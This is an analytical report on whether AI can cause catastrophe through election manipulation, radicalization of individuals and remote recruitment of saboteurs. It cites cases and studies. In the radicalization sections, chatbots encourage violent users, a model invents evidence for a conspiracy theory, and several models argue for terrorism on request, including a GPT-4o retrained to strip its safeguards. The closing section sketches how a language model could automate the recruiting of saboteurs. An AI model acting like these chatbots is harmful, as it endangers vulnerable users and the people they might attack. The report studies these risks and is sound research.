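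Nobody knows in advance which race will be decided by 537 votes, so a campaign has to spread its texts over many races, most of which will be decided by much larger margins. Its opponents can send texts too. AI is therefore most likely to swing an election by shifting a few votes in a nearly tied race, which a storm or a badly designed ballot could also have swung.

### Tadepalli's argument, and what polls can detect

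Tadepalli concludes from the midterms that AI's persuasive power in experiments doesn't carry over to real life. He argues that if AI messages were changing minds, the party that sent most of them should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Republicans did most of the AI spending, so they should have beaten their polls, but polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

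Republicans did worse than the polls predicted. Late polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the national House vote, and they were on course to win by about 14, according to Morris (2026) in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. Across all the contests he examined, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998.

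The typical polling error is the main problem with Tadepalli's inference. Suppose AI had improved the Republicans' national margin by one point. Without it, the Democrats would have won by 15 points instead of 14, and the polls would have been off by one more point. Nobody could have told the difference, because polls regularly miss by two or three points for reasons unrelated to AI.

Polling errors also can't reveal persuasion that happened before the polls. If an advertisement changed someone's mind in September, that person would have told pollsters their new choice in October, and the polls would have recorded it correctly.

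Morris attributes most of the 2026 polling error to turnout. Pollsters reached a representative group of people but guessed wrong about which of them would vote. He compared his final poll with a survey of people who voted to see how many had changed parties. In the poll, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters who said they would definitely vote planned to support a Democrat for the House. In the survey of voters, 7% of his 2024 voters had done so. The difference is within the margin of error, but a small success for Republican persuasion could also produce it.

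Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, attributes about half of the five-point error in the national vote to young voters, who swung to the Democrats more than any other age group. Neither explanation involves AI. But if pollsters can't agree on what caused an error that large, they are unlikely to detect a half-point AI effect within it.

The midterms make a large effect unlikely. If AI had moved the national vote towards the Republicans by 10 points, as the chatbots moved voters in Canada and Poland, the Democrats would have won by 24 points without it. Tadepalli is right that no such shift happened. The results are compatible with an effect of a point or less, which is roughly what one would expect from a covertly slanted chatbot, based on the eight-week experiment.

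Campaigns could measure the effect much better themselves. Before it starts texting, a campaign could randomly choose some precincts to leave out, then compare their official results with those of the precincts it texted. Random selection would determine which precincts got the texts, much as hills helped determine which villages could receive the broadcasts in the study of RTLM.

### A fake video that chatbots repeated

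On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed student falsely accused Talarico of sexual abuse. The video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had made a similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president.

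The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to people who asked about it. AI Overview cited web pages that didn't mention it. When a claim is only a few hours old, a chatbot may have no reliable reporting to draw on and so repeat the lie. The Council on Foreign Relations isn't sure whether the group meant to influence chatbots or did so by chance.

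This differs from the slanted chatbots in the previous section because nobody had to control the company. Users also chose to ask the chatbots about Talarico. But someone who asks whether a candidate has faced an accusation has probably already heard it, so the chatbots may have confirmed the story more often than they introduced it.

Talarico won by 12.1 points, 9.5 more than his lead in the final polling average, according to preliminary counts in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026). The Texas race for governor, held on the same day, offers a rough comparison because this video didn't target the Democratic candidate, Gina Hinojosa. She beat her polls by 9.4 points. If the video had cost Talarico several points after the final polls, he should have beaten his polls by less than she beat hers.

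The comparison can't detect an effect as small as one point, or one that the final polls already reflected, and the two candidates had different opponents. Still, the comparison suggests that 850,000 views and three misinformed chatbots did Talarico little damage.

### How far AI-assisted influence operations have reached

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used its models. It rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform. Higher categories cover material that reaches mainstream media or that celebrities share, and Category 6 covers operations that call for violence or provoke a policy response.

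None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2. Tadepalli calls them hilariously ineffective and says many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Some later operations did better. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a Chinese operation had used its models to write Spanish-language articles criticizing the US. Mainstream newspapers in Latin America published some of them, sometimes as paid content. The Talarico video would probably also rank higher than the first five, since chatbots on other companies' services repeated it.

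These operations all relied on other people's audiences. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the same tactic in earlier Russian campaigns, which placed articles in independent news sites in 2016, hired unwitting freelance journalists in 2020 and paid popular American influencers in 2024. AI makes articles and videos cheaper to produce, but the campaigns still need other people's audiences to reach readers and viewers. Neither the newspaper articles nor the video views show that anyone changed their mind.

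### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who admired Vladimir Putin, was in single digits in most opinion polls until shortly before Romania's presidential election. He reported spending nothing on his campaign. On November 24, 2024, he came first with 22.9% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a center-right mayor, beat the prime minister to second place by about 2,700 votes.

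Georgescu did much of his campaigning on TikTok. On December 4, Romania's president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. According to the documents, about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in its last two weeks, including hundreds that dated from 2016 but had barely posted before. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted Georgescu. The intelligence agencies also counted more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems, but they did not claim that anyone had altered votes, and a recount had confirmed the result.

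On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad had already started voting. The court held that the campaign had distorted voters' choice and given one candidate an unfair advantage, partly through the hidden use of digital technology and AI.

The documents suggested that a state was behind the campaign and described similar Russian operations elsewhere, but they contained no public proof that Russia had run this one. Two weeks later the investigative site Snoop reported the tax authority's finding that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu. The influencers described an ideal president without naming anybody, and commenters supplied Georgescu's name. The party's contractor said others had hijacked the campaign.

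TikTok said it had removed a network of more than 27,000 accounts that used a commercial seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and a far-right party. Anyone with money can hire such a seller, so the network's existence doesn't reveal who paid for it. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general blamed a Russian campaign of cyberattacks and online manipulation. He charged Georgescu with plotting against the constitutional order, but the charges concerned an alleged plan for violent unrest after the annulment. Georgescu denied wrongdoing.

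Several groups therefore probably promoted Georgescu, for different reasons, and Russia was probably one of them. AI's role is clearer. Chatbots and AI-written arguments, the subject of the persuasion experiments, had at most a small role. The published evidence is of paid influencers, coordinated comments and real footage of the candidate talking, running and riding a horse. TikTok's recommendation software, which is a form of AI, then showed this material to millions of people. The European Commission opened an investigation into that software in December 2024.

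Nobody has measured how many votes the campaign won, but the rerun in May 2025 offers a hint. The electoral authorities had barred Georgescu, and many of his supporters turned to George Simion, another nationalist. Simion received 41.0% of the first-round vote, compared with 36.8% for the two men combined in 2024. Nationalist support evidently did not come from TikTok, although TikTok may have made Georgescu the nationalists' candidate. Anger at the annulment may have added to that support in the rerun. Simion then lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4% to 53.6%.

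### Whether a swung election is a catastrophe

Romania is the best example of why AI-enabled manipulation might not reach catastrophic scale. It annulled a tainted presidential vote and had a new president less than six months later, without a war or a collapse of the state. Even when an election stands, the winner's term ends. American voters gave Trump the presidency in 2024 and took both houses of Congress from his party two years later. Elections are supposed to make political outcomes reversible, and OpenAI's safety framework uses reversibility as a formal criterion.

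It also seems odd to call a candidate's election a catastrophe because a persuader helped, when nearly half the voters would have chosen the same person anyway. A government's decisions can easily be worth tens of billions of pounds, the British threshold for a catastrophe. If that were enough, every close national election and every effective campaign advertisement would be a potential catastrophe.

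The opposing argument is that a winner can do harm that no later election can undo. A 537-vote margin in Florida made George W. Bush president in 2000, and in 2003 he invaded Iraq, where well over 100,000 civilians died violently. Al Gore might have invaded too, but if he wouldn't have, a few hundred votes led to the war.

A chance of such an outcome may be enough. If one swung election in 100 led to an avoidable war that killed 100,000 people, the average would be 1,000 deaths per swung election, which is the British threshold. Some swung elections would also prevent wars, and the deaths caused and prevented would roughly cancel out if the persuader's choice of candidate had nothing to do with war. They wouldn't if persuaders tended to back reckless candidates, as a foreign power that wanted to weaken a country might.

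A winner can also dismantle the means of correcting a manipulated election. Hitler's government used state radio in the March 1933 election campaign, and no free election followed until after the war. A modern government could keep holding elections and still become very hard to remove if it controlled a chatbot that much of the country used.

Suppose a governing party's share of the vote averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each election is independent of the last. The party would win half its elections and have about a 3% chance of winning five in a row. The table shows how a permanent advantage would change these odds.

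| Advantage in vote share | Chance of winning one election | Chance of winning five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| 1 point | 63% | 10% |
| 3 points | 84% | 42% |

Voters can usually correct a single swung election because the next one is fair. A lasting advantage removes that protection, even if nobody cancels an election. No one has shown that a slanted chatbot can produce a three-point effect in a real election, but paid experiments have found far larger effects.

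Whether a swung election is catastrophic depends mostly on whether the loser has a fair chance next time. A country with independent courts, a free press and several competing AI companies would suffer serious harm but could probably repair it. If the election brings to power a party willing to take over those institutions, the result could meet any reasonable definition of a catastrophe. The manipulation would then be an enabling harm, because the government's police and soldiers would do most of the damage.

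### Doubt about a valid result

An influence operation can also do damage without changing any votes, by convincing the losing side that the election was stolen. Telling angry people what they already suspect is much easier than winning over people in the middle. In January 2021, a crowd that believed false claims of fraud attacked the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Joe Biden's victory.

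In an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that AI contributes to conspiracy theories about elections and that officials increasingly face threats of violence because of such claims. Norden thinks American elections have become much more secure over the past two decades. But the Trump administration has itself spread falsehoods about them, and has cut the training, security services and information sharing that the federal government used to offer local officials. He says many of these officials would now refuse the help because they no longer trust the federal government.

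In Norden's account, AI is one contributor among several, and probably not the largest. A president who says an election was stolen reaches more people than any influence operation OpenAI has reported.

Fear of AI manipulation can itself cast doubt on a valid result. After Simion lost Romania's rerun, he asked the Constitutional Court to annul that election too, alleging foreign interference and citing the court's own December 2024 decision. The court rejected the request. Any losing candidate can make a similar claim, and nobody can fully disprove it because small effects on votes are hard to detect.

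The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, and that classified intelligence alone is not enough to justify it. That standard protects voters from a government that invents foreign interference to cancel a defeat. It also means that courts will often have to let a manipulated result stand, because the winner will have been in office for months by the time investigators have proof.

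## Chatbots and the radicalization of individuals

A persuader usually has to change hundreds or thousands of votes to swing even a close election, but a shooting needs only one attacker. A chatbot with no measurable effect on its average user could therefore still cause a shooting. Chatbots have figured in a growing number of attacks and plots since 2021, but it is much harder to tell whether they made anyone violent, because most of the people involved were angry, ill or already planning something.

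### The Windsor Castle crossbow case

On the morning of December 25, 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on Replika, an app that offers artificial friends and partners. The judge described their exchanges when he sentenced Chail (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*).

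Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin, and later that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, Sarai said it didn't think so. Three days before the attack, he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him this would be all right. On December 24, he wrote that he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

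Chail formed his plan before he began talking to Sarai. He said he had conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of unarmed Indians. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, in some cases to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on November 9, before joining Replika on December 2.

Hilliard accepted that Chail was psychotic by the time he entered the castle grounds, and that he had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. But the psychosis had begun in September at the earliest, so it did not give him the idea of killing the Queen. Chail received nine years in custody, which he began in a secure hospital.

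The judge did not find that the chatbot had caused the attempt. He recorded one psychiatrist's opinion that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot seemed to give him. Another psychiatrist, instructed by the prosecution, thought the chatbot's supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions.

Sarai may also have saved a life. On December 11 it had told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds and gave himself up, and Hilliard accepted his account. Software built to please a lonely user could easily produce both the reassurance and the encouragement to live, depending on what he had just typed.

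### Later cases, established and alleged

The deadliest recent case is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. DW reported that Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother, her stepbrother, five children and a teacher, and then herself. OpenAI's misuse scans had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, and the company had banned her without telling the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI says she got around the ban with a second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police.

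ChatGPT's contribution is still only alleged. One lawsuit alleges that it acted as the attacker's trusted confidante, collaborator and ally (Fortune, 2026). Victims' families filed seven more suits in April, and survivors filed 30 in September. The survivors argue that OpenAI should have warned the police (The New York Times, 2026), which could be true even if ChatGPT did nothing to radicalize the attacker.

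Another suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The strongest claim about persuasion comes from a lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who killed himself. According to the Miami Herald, the father alleges that Google's Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was conscious and in love with him, and that he had to free it from captivity, then sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). According to the complaint, he went there but gave up when a truck he was expecting never arrived. If this is accurate, Gemini supplied the motive and the target as well as the encouragement,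 which nobody claims Sarai did. However, the complaint gives only one side's account of the conversations.

In most other known cases, AI seems to have helped with planning. A Sydney teenager who admitted preparing a terrorist attack at 14 used AI to plan it, but told the court that he first saw extremist material on TikTok (Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI*, 2026). The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has found at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI (ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, 2026). A database described in Small Wars Journal (2025) covers plotters who used AI to learn techniques, picture the attack and refine their tactics.

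In the largest count, the organization Tech Against Terrorism found more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, with more than 70 deaths in total (Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*). Someone who asks a chatbot how to carry out an attack has usually already decided to attack, so these counts provide little evidence about whether chatbots radicalize people.

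### How chatbots answer people with violent ideas

Chat logs offer more direct evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people whom chatbots had reportedly harmed. In 82 messages, users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3% in one place and 17% in another.

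One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he bring her back first and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm, so their percentages don't apply to ordinary users, but people like those they studied matter most for a risk that comes from rare, extreme cases.

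The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, sent ten chatbots scripted messages that expressed antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and collected about 1,800 replies. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) rated one in 30 of the replies from mainstream chatbots as high-risk, compared with 162 out of 180 from Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab. High-risk replies more often endorsed a hateful narrative than called for violence.

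Among the mainstream systems, companion apps were riskier than general-purpose chatbots because they more often validated the user uncritically, as Sarai had. The average risk rating rose during conversations, from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations down. No real users took part, so the study shows what chatbots might tell a person drifting towards extremism, but not how that person would react.

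### Whether models will argue for violence on request

A recruiter might instead instruct a chatbot to radicalize people. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, tested whether leading models would comply (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*). In each test, the researchers told one model to persuade a user of a statement, a second model played the user, and a third judged whether the first had tried. The 600 statements ranged from "cake is better than pie" to calls for kidnapping and terrorism.

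Models that refused to help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining ISIS, and GPT-4o-mini tried to convince the simulated user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade the user on around 30% of the most harmful topics. After researchers retrained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it almost never refused.

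By February 2026 the companies' models had diverged. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always refused to argue for clearly harmful acts, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always complied, even for mass murder and torture. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's behavior depended partly on its settings and instructions. It tried to persuade in about 90% of cases when set to reason briefly and in about 25% when set to reason at length. Removing two sentences from the instructions, including one that told it to persuade as if its life depended on it, lowered the rate to 75%.

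These figures measure how often models try to persuade, not whether they succeed. A weak argument for joining ISIS counts the same as a strong one, and no person read either. Kowal and colleagues chose this measure because researchers can't ethically try to turn people into terrorists. Refusals also protect against recruiters only until the recruiters find a more willing model, and the retrained GPT-4o shows how they could make one.

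### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Researchers have tried both to strengthen and to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, the closest thing to extremism that they have tried to change in both directions. Linch cites an experiment from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which believers described a theory and their reasons for accepting it. GPT-4 Turbo answered with evidence tailored to those reasons, which reduced their belief by about 20%.

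*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. The team had inconsistently applied its rules for excluding participants, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

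The method also works on antisemitic conspiracy theories, which have long been linked to violence. In an experiment with 1,224 people who believed such theories, conversations with an AI reduced their belief and improved attitudes toward Jews among those who had viewed Jews unfavorably (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between these effects could be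 due to chance. The ordinary version was nearly as effective. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o invented evidence for it.

Large shifts away from a theory were more common than large shifts towards it. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7% of those who heard arguments in favor moved that far towards it. Corrections straight after the conversation more than reversed the increase in belief, and the chemtrails participant finished at 10%, but an extremist's chatbot would not offer a correction.

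Safeguards made a large difference. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief in conspiracy theories from about 12 points to 4.6, though it still misled people by selecting true facts and leaving out context. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Anthropic had evidently trained Claude to refuse requests to call for murder more thoroughly than requests to promote false claims about chemtrails.

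These participants were undecided, and few people who believe conspiracy theories ever hurt anyone. The experiments show that AI can give someone a belief that might become one of their reasons for an attack, but this falls far short of turning them into an attacker.

### One attack per ten million users

Kowal and colleagues argue that even a small success rate could do serious harm. If a chatbot with a billion users led one in ten million of them to commit an attack, there would be 100 attacks.

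If chatbots led one in 10 million users to commit an attack, no feasible experiment could detect the effect, because researchers would need about 30 million participants for a 95% chance of seeing even one attack. The effect would not show up in average attitudes either. If every attacker moved from 0 to 100 on a scale of support for violence and nobody else moved, the average would rise by 0.00001 points.

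It wouldn't show up in crime statistics either. Between five and six people in every 100,000 worldwide die by homicide each year. If chatbot users killed at a similar rate, a billion of them would commit roughly 50,000 killings a year without any encouragement from AI. A hundred more would raise the total by 0.2%.

The rate of one in ten million is invented, and the public record suggests it may be too high. Tech Against Terrorism's 30 or so cases amount to about one per 33 million if there are a billion users, and that count includes people who only used AI for planning. But chat logs are private, so investigators may have missed many cases or never made them public.

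### Attackers who would have attacked anyway

The same arithmetic explains why a chat log on an attacker's phone proves so little. Once a billion people use chatbots, many murderers will be among them, just as many murderers use search engines. The relevant number is:

net attacks = attacks that chatbots cause − attacks that chatbots prevent

Chail had a target, a motive and a crossbow before he started talking to the chatbot Sarai. Without it, he might well have gone to Windsor anyway, and he might also have fired. If the Gavalas family's allegations are accurate, Gavalas would not have gone to the airport without a chatbot's influence.

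There is no record of the attacks that chatbots may have prevented. If 1,000 of the billion users intended to attack somebody and chatbots talked 10% of them out of it, that would offset the hypothetical 100 attacks. The conspiracy experiments make it plausible that chatbots dissuade some people, but Moore and colleagues' logs are some evidence against this.

Companies can also prevent violence by reporting threats. A court gave a former Goldman Sachs analyst eight years' probation after OpenAI told the FBI about his conversations concerning threats against his ex-girlfriend, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026). He may never have carried out a threat. OpenAI had a similar opportunity to make a report in the Tumbler Ridge case and didn't do so.

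Even if chatbots prevented as much violence as they caused, that wouldn't settle what a company should do, because the victims of the attacks they caused would still have been harmed. A company that trained its model to stop encouraging violent users could reduce the violence it causes without reducing the violence it prevents.

### Whether scattered attacks make a catastrophe

A hundred attacks as deadly as the one at Tumbler Ridge would kill 800 people, slightly below the British threshold of 1,000 deaths for a catastrophe. Most attacks kill far fewer people than that one did. The British threshold also applies to a single event in one country, while these attacks would be spread across the world and perhaps over years.

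Frontier safety frameworks concentrate on harm that arrives too suddenly for anyone to learn from a first mistake. If a chatbot instead caused one attack every few days, its maker could look for a common cause and change the model after the first ten. The deaths would be just as serious, but product recalls, lawsuits and police work seem able to deal with this sort of danger.

The argument fails if the attacks happen at the same time. A faulty update reaches every user at once, and someone who took control of a popular chatbot could urge its most unstable users to act on the same day. Simultaneous attacks could overwhelm the police or provoke reprisals far deadlier than the attacks. No known case fits this pattern, and a recruiter who wants simultaneous attacks may find it easier to pay people than to convert them. The argument also fails if one of the hundred attackers has a weapon that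 can kill thousands.

### From individuals to a population

Radicalizing a population means making violence acceptable to many people, as RTLM helped to do in Rwanda, rather than driving a few unstable people to attack. But a small shift across a whole population can also greatly increase the number of people at the extreme. Suppose readiness for violence follows a bell curve and only the most extreme one in ten million people attack. If everyone moved towards violence by 0.034 standard deviations, the size of the covert chatbot's effect in the eight-week experiment, the number of attackers per billion would rise from 100 to about 120. If everyone moved by 0.36, the size of the single open conversation's effect, it would rise to about 650.

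This is only an illustration. Readiness for violence may not follow a bell curve that far from the average, and opinions on economic policy are much easier to change than willingness to kill.

There is no direct evidence that chatbots have radicalized a population. Mainstream chatbots mostly seem to discourage hatred, since more than half of those that Dukić and colleagues tested typically challenged or redirected hateful messages. Arya reinforces such messages, but people have to seek it out. The main danger would come from an owner or government that ordered a popular chatbot to spread hatred. Three of the four newest models in the conspiracy experiments did mislead people when told to.

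Those experiments also suggest why private persuasion might not turn into a movement. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After conversations with Claude or Grok that promoted the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor rose by less than 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Conversations against the theory cut that share by about 24 points across the four models. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, so a chatbot could win many converts who keep their new belief to themselves.

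## Saboteurs recruited online

A recruiter who can pay people doesn't need to radicalize them. Since at least 2023, people working for Russia have used messaging apps to hire strangers across Europe, who have set fires, photographed railways and carried parcels, sometimes without knowing what was inside. The recruiters seem to have been human, so the campaign shows what remote recruitment can achieve without AI. The attacks have continued steadily but have not caused mass casualties.

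### The London warehouse fire

On the night of March 20, 2024, two young men set fire to warehouses in East London that handled satellite equipment and humanitarian aid for Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a mercenary organization that the Russian state had taken over, commissioned the attack, according to the Central Criminal Court's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025).

Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicester, had joined a Wagner chat group on Telegram nine months earlier. Two anonymous accounts offered him money for "missions". He passed this one to an online contact, Jake Reeves. Reeves offered it to a friend from college, who brought in two more men. Of the five men convicted of the arson, only Earl knew at the time that the attack was for Russia. Someone online had told Reeves that the target was a "bad person".

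The fire did about £1.3 million of damage. Flats stood five meters from the warehouse wall, but nobody was hurt. Earl's clients complained that the job was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl said he received €5,000. Reeves had expected £8,000, and his college friend said Reeves had offered him £20,000, but there is no sign that either got any money.

Earl then began planning to kidnap a Russian dissident and attack the man's restaurant and wine shop. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, and he received 17 years in custody. He presented himself as a lonely youth whom the Russians had groomed. The judge didn't believe this and attributed his crimes mainly to "simple and ugly greed". She thought his occasional praise for Russia might have been role play.

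### Incidents and damage

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism counted 151 incidents linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026, ranging from graffiti to explosives (ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026)). The Associated Press has also tracked more than 150, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Both figures are probably too low, because many cases become public only when an investigation ends. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but its authorities rarely identify the culprits, so an unknown share may have nothing to do with Russia.

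The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London, found that Russian sabotage in Europe rose 16% in the year to September 2026. Arson attacks went from 7 to 14 and incidents with explosive devices from 4 to 11, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026).

Some commentators doubt that Russia is behind so much of this, as in Responsible Statecraft's *Evidence of a Russian 'hybrid war' in Europe is vanishingly thin* (2026). Courts have tested the evidence in only some of the cases. But whoever paid, anonymous accounts could find people to do the work, and that matters more for judging remote recruitment.

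In one of the most destructive attacks, a fire in May 2024 destroyed a Warsaw shopping center with about 1,400 shops and service outlets. Polish authorities concluded that Russian intelligence had ordered the attack, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026). Most incidents did far less damage. An earlier IISS report, which The Odessa Journal summarized, found that the campaign had not caused mass civilian casualties.

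The campaign also hasn't achieved its apparent political aim. European governments are still arming Ukraine, and their defense spending rose around 12% in both 2024 and 2025. Kinga Redlowska, who has studied the campaign's finances, argues that even failed attacks serve Russia by spreading fear and using up security resources (The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026)).

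### Money, belief and deceit

ICCT has details of 172 perpetrators. About 95% were ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence, and money was their most important motive. Recruiters often started them on small tasks for very little pay, then gave them bigger tasks for more money. About half traveled to the target country for the job, and most of these travelers earned only a few hundred euros.

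Only 26 of the 172 clearly supported the Kremlin, and most of them were willing to take its money. The number may be too high, because ICCT includes Earl's group in the 26. The judge found that Earl acted mainly out of greed and that the other arsonists didn't know whom they were working for.

Deceit helped the recruiters. Many recruits didn't know who the client was, and some couriers didn't know what they were carrying. In one case, after a hired arsonist failed, the recruiters offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of color lived in the targeted house.

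Lying to recruits about the task matters most for deadly attacks, because people who will burn a building for money may not be willing to kill, while a courier who thinks a parcel is harmless has no such qualms. Ashton Evans, a drug dealer whom Earl approached about the wine shop, agreed to arrange an attack for £25,000 but wanted it done without hurting anyone. Earl also said he hoped nobody would be harmed, though the judge noted that the risk didn't deter him.

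Much of this isn't manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues use the term. Earl knew what he was selling and to whom, so Wagner bought his help rather than tricking him. A safety test that looks only for manipulation could miss an open offer of cash for arson, just as it could miss the deals Binder describes.

### What limited the harm

The recruits were cheap partly because they weren't very good. Security cameras filmed the London arsonists, and one of them dropped a knife at the scene. They were also unreliable. Reeves may have discussed the second plot only to get the money he thought Earl owed him for the first. Evans told police that he had been stringing Earl along to get a refund on some bad cocaine, but the jury convicted him of withholding information about terrorism.

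Roughly 90% of the perpetrators in ICCT's data worked with at least one other person, so an arrest can lead police to the rest of the group. In Poland, 16 of the 29 incidents that IISS recorded in the year to September 2026 led to arrests. European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*. But when police arrest an arsonist in London, the recruiter in Russia can hire someone else.

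Russia seems to have noticed these weaknesses. Poland's internal security service said in May 2026 that Russia was shifting from individual recruits to "professional" networks. IISS also sees a growing number of semi-skilled recruits who can use more complex methods, although unskilled recruits are still by far the largest group.

### What AI would change

AI would reduce the recruiter's labor. Oemis Romagoza Durruthy, a Cuban-born dance teacher in Russia, recruited at least a dozen saboteurs in four EU countries in 2024 (UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*), or about one a month. A language model could hold thousands of recruiting conversations at once, in any major language. It could keep replying to people who boast, haggle or disappear for a week, and lead each recruit from small tasks to larger ones.

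How much money this would save depends on what the job pays. Suppose a recruiter costs €3,000 a month and finds one saboteur a month. If the attack pays €5,000, as Earl said his did, the total is €8,000, and an AI that recruited for free would save a little over a third. If the job pays €300, the total falls from €3,300 to €300, a saving of more than 90%. AI would therefore make the biggest difference to petty jobs such as graffiti.

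As with propaganda, AI would help a small extremist group more than a state, which can already afford the labor. But the group would still need money and somewhere to find recruits. Wagner, for example, advertised on a Telegram channel with more than 500,000 subscribers.

Trust is harder to automate. A recruit has to believe that an anonymous account will pay him, and the London arsonists' belief was misplaced. Below Reeves, everyone in that case was recruited by a friend or acquaintance, and ICCT found that friends were also crucial in recruiting young people elsewhere. An AI can persuade one man to ask his friends, but it can't replace the trust they already have in him.

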